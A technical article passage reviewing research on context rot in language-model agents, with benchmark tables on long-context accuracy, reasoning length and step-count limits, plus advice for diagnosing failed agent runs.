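| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
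| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Part of the decline on the right of the table comes from windows that were too short. With 128K tokens of material, Claude Opus 4.5's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its 200K window, and the harness cut off the oldest text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are better evidence of context rot. Their runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, well within their windows, but their scores still fell by 33 and 43 points between 8K and 128K tokens of material.

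Even these two declines aren't purely an effect of length, because a larger environment also means more work. An agent that records each course correctly 99% of the time would get all of 10 courses right 90% of the time, but all of 100 courses only 37% of the time, even with no context rot.

The errors suggest that both causes matter. One agent fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found none that qualified, and stopped. Another correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46. The number of tool calls stopped growing once the material passed about 96K tokens, so the agents read a smaller share of it as it grew.

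Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce the load at 128K. Compaction moved the scores of the three models they tried it on by less than 3 points, which is well within chance for 75 runs. Letting the model write code that called the tools and returned only the final result did better:

- GPT-5.2 rose from 38.7% to 49.3%.
- Gemini 3 Flash rose from 21.3% to 30.7%.
- DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 10.7% to 24.0%.

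The program kept intermediate results out of the context, but it also looped over the pages instead of stopping after the first. The gain therefore came from both a shorter context and more thorough reading.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In results collected by *Context as an Environment* (2026), MiniMax M3 solves 49.3% at 256K with a simple agent loop, compared with 5.3% for MiniMax M2.1. Scroll, the paper's own system, manages its context through code and solves 86.7% with Qwen3.8-Max. These comparisons change both the model and the harness, and the harness matters a good deal. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models on LOCA-bench and found that which one did best depended on the harness.

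### Models of late 2026

The strongest new models show almost no context rot on some tests. OpenAI's eight-needle test puts eight similar items, such as poems on one topic, into a long text and asks for a particular one, such as the fourth. According to CodingFleet, a third-party blog, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% with 4K to 8K tokens and 83.1% with 64K to 128K. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, scored 100% with 256K to 512K tokens and 96.3% with 512K to a million.

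Models still lose accuracy on harder tests as the context grows. On GraphWalks, where the model follows links through a network, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256K tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by Agentpedia, another third-party site. But as Hong and colleagues point out, a longer GraphWalks prompt contains a larger network, so the task gets harder too.

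Tests on small inputs are more relevant to short windows. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and the decision model Jev on two benchmarks with 4K, 8K and 16K tokens of input. All three became less accurate as the input grew, and they made the least use of evidence near the middle. An operator with a 16K window may therefore get better results by filling only part of it.

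### A bug fix in one response

Agents seem to do well on SWE-bench partly because they pick out a small amount of relevant text. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* reports that GPT-5-nano solved 31% of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks as an agent, in runs that mostly stayed under 30,000 tokens. The researchers then put every file the fix required into a single 64,000-token prompt, along with other code from the project, and asked for the fix in one response. GPT-5-nano solved none, and Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same Qwen model solved about 30% of the full benchmark as an agent, before any extra training.

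Many of the failed fixes had wrong line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist. An agent would have seen an error message and tried again, but these fixes had to be written in a single response. The study has no matching test with a short prompt, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from the 64,000-token prompt and how much from having only one try. The agent runs don't settle this either. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, but harder bugs also take more steps, and the researchers leave open whether length contributed to the failures.

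*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) shows that cutting tokens alone isn't enough to improve results. In its experiments, agents repeatedly try to improve a solution, with a record of earlier attempts in the prompt. A method called folding fitted more past attempts into an average of 12,100 tokens than the standard harness fitted into 18,400. After the first tenth of a run, 12.0% of attempts with folding beat every earlier attempt, compared with 10.2% for the standard harness and 9.7% for ordinary compaction. During the first tenth, when there was little history to manage, the three methods were within about one percentage point of each other.

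### Shorter reasoning in a fuller window

Reasoning models also think for less time when their context contains unrelated text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, first alone and then after a long passage of Shakespeare.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
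|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The models understood the task, and the Shakespeare came up only briefly in their traces, if at all. They mostly saved tokens by checking their answers less. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 12.4% fewer tokens than usual, but the rest of the trace was 36.1% shorter.

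To test whether the surrounding text caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished traces, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model regenerate those tokens with different amounts of filler in the prompt. The reasoning before the cut was the same regardless of the amount of filler. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no filler, 26% with 128 tokens of filler, and 46% with 16,000. It also wrote "wait" less than half as often with 16,000 tokens of filler as with none.

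Less checking doesn't always do much harm. The largest reduction, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions as the second problem in a conversation, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. In repeated runs of 30 mathematics problems, most of the harm was on the medium and hard ones. Telling the models to ignore the extra text, or training them to, helped only a little.

This may explain why Aghajohari and colleagues' models reasoned for longer, and often scored higher, when the program kept clearing their context. It also means that an agent in a crowded window can reason less both because it has less room and because it uses less of the room it has.

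### Errors that a larger window doesn't prevent

Some reasoning fails long before the context window is full. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this with puzzles in which a model rearranges a list of up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. One wrong intermediate list usually makes the final answer wrong.

Their model assumes that the chance of an error rises as the reasoning goes on. At step d it is

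e(d) = e₀ + g·d/L

where e₀ is the basic error rate, g sets how fast the rate rises, and L is a length measured in reasoning steps. Despite the letter, L has nothing to do with the size of the context window. The chance of getting step d right is 1 − e(d), which is at most exp(−e(d)). Multiplying m such chances means adding the exponents, and the numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m + 1)/2. So

P(all m steps right) ≤ exp(−m·e₀ − g·m(m + 1)/(2L))

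For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues estimate e₀ = 0.02 and g/L = 0.001, so the error rate rises from 2.1% at the first step to 4.2% at the 22nd. For 22 steps, the first term is 22 × 0.02 = 0.44 and the second is 0.001 × 22 × 23/2 = 0.253, which gives an accuracy of exp(−0.693), or 50%. They call the number of steps at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon, and across twelve models it fell between 19 and 31 steps. For 30 steps, the formula gives 34%, which matches GPT-4o's measured accuracy, although they estimated the two constants from the same results.

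Guo and colleagues then capped the context window of Llama-3.3-70B and measured the horizon again.

| Cap | Horizon (steps) |
|---|---|
| 128K | 28 |
| 64K | 28 |
| 32K | 28 |
| 16K | 28 |
| 8K | 27 |

They conclude that the window doesn't set the horizon. That is right for these sizes, but the model's traces averaged only 1,423 tokens, so even the 8K cap would rarely have removed anything. The model lost track of the list within a small part of any of these windows, which means the experiment can't show what happens when a window is too short for the trace.

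Llama's horizon also fits poorly with its other results. Its horizon is six steps longer than GPT-4o's, yet it solved fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20 steps (24.6% versus 28.3%).

Guo and colleagues see the horizon as a limit set by the architecture, partly because training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct traces improved its results on the deeper puzzles by only 0.9 points. But Brösamle and Eckstein's small transformers solved Sudokus that took over a million tokens, and PENCIL's models also handled long searches. Those models had much more specialised training and kept only a compact working state in context. The limit may apply only to general models that write one ordinary trace.

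The twelve models are also old by late 2026, and the newest is Claude Opus 4.5. Tools remove much of the limit. With a program that solves the puzzle exactly, the models got 76 to 94% of the deeper puzzles right, compared with 17 to 42% without it. This is close to the most a tool could help, because the program returned the whole solution.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) separated the number of steps from the length of the context more directly. Nine models, also mostly old ones, performed 2 to 32 dependent operations, such as updating account balances. With the full history in view, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. When the harness shortened the history and carried the state forward, each doubling cut the odds by about 50%. When all the operations were given in a single message, the odds fell at about the same rate as with the full history.

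Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that shortening the context makes it worse. The first conclusion is convincing for these tasks. The second probably reflects how little context rot there was to remove, since 32 short operations make a short history. Cutting that history would lose useful state without any benefit.

### Finding the cause of a failed run

The log of a failed run often shows whether the agent ran out of context. The clearest sign is an "incomplete" response or an overflowed request. Lewis also counts runs that fill the window before the agent first edits the code. To predict this, he measures how many tokens an agent reads before its first edit when it has a large window, then divides that by the size of the small window. An agent that reads 15,000 tokens before editing would fill 73% of a 20,480-token window.

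If no call hit a limit, the next step is to examine the first wrong step and the request that produced it. If the request lacks a fact because the harness removed it earlier, the likely cause is the short window or the compaction method. If the fact was there and the model got it wrong, as with the vibration value of 1.61, a longer window wouldn't have helped.

Rerunning that step several times, as in Min and colleagues' counterfactual continuations, gives stronger evidence. The operator needs two versions of the context from just before the error. One has the full history in a larger window, and the other has only the task, the current state and the facts the step needs.

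| Version that fixes the step | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only the full history | The short context lacked something | A larger window, or compaction that keeps more |
| Only the short prompt | Context rot | Earlier compaction, or fewer old results in view |
| Both | The failed request left out or buried a fact | Better selection of what stays |
| Neither | The step is too hard for the model | A tool or a stronger model |

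Reruns can miss small error rates. A step that fails 4% of the time would succeed in all ten reruns about two-thirds of the time, even with the original context. If the step usually succeeds with every version of the context, the run probably failed because it had many such steps, and checking intermediate results will help more than changing the window.

An operator can also measure the limit in advance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's effective context length as the largest context at which it still meets a chosen level of reliability on a particular kind of work. To measure it, the operator runs the same tasks several times at each of several context sizes, using controlled additions to the text so that differences in task difficulty aren't mistaken for effects of length. At a required accuracy of 90%, the effective length is below 3,750 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B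 adding up variables and above 512,000 for GPT-6 Astra on the eight-needle test.
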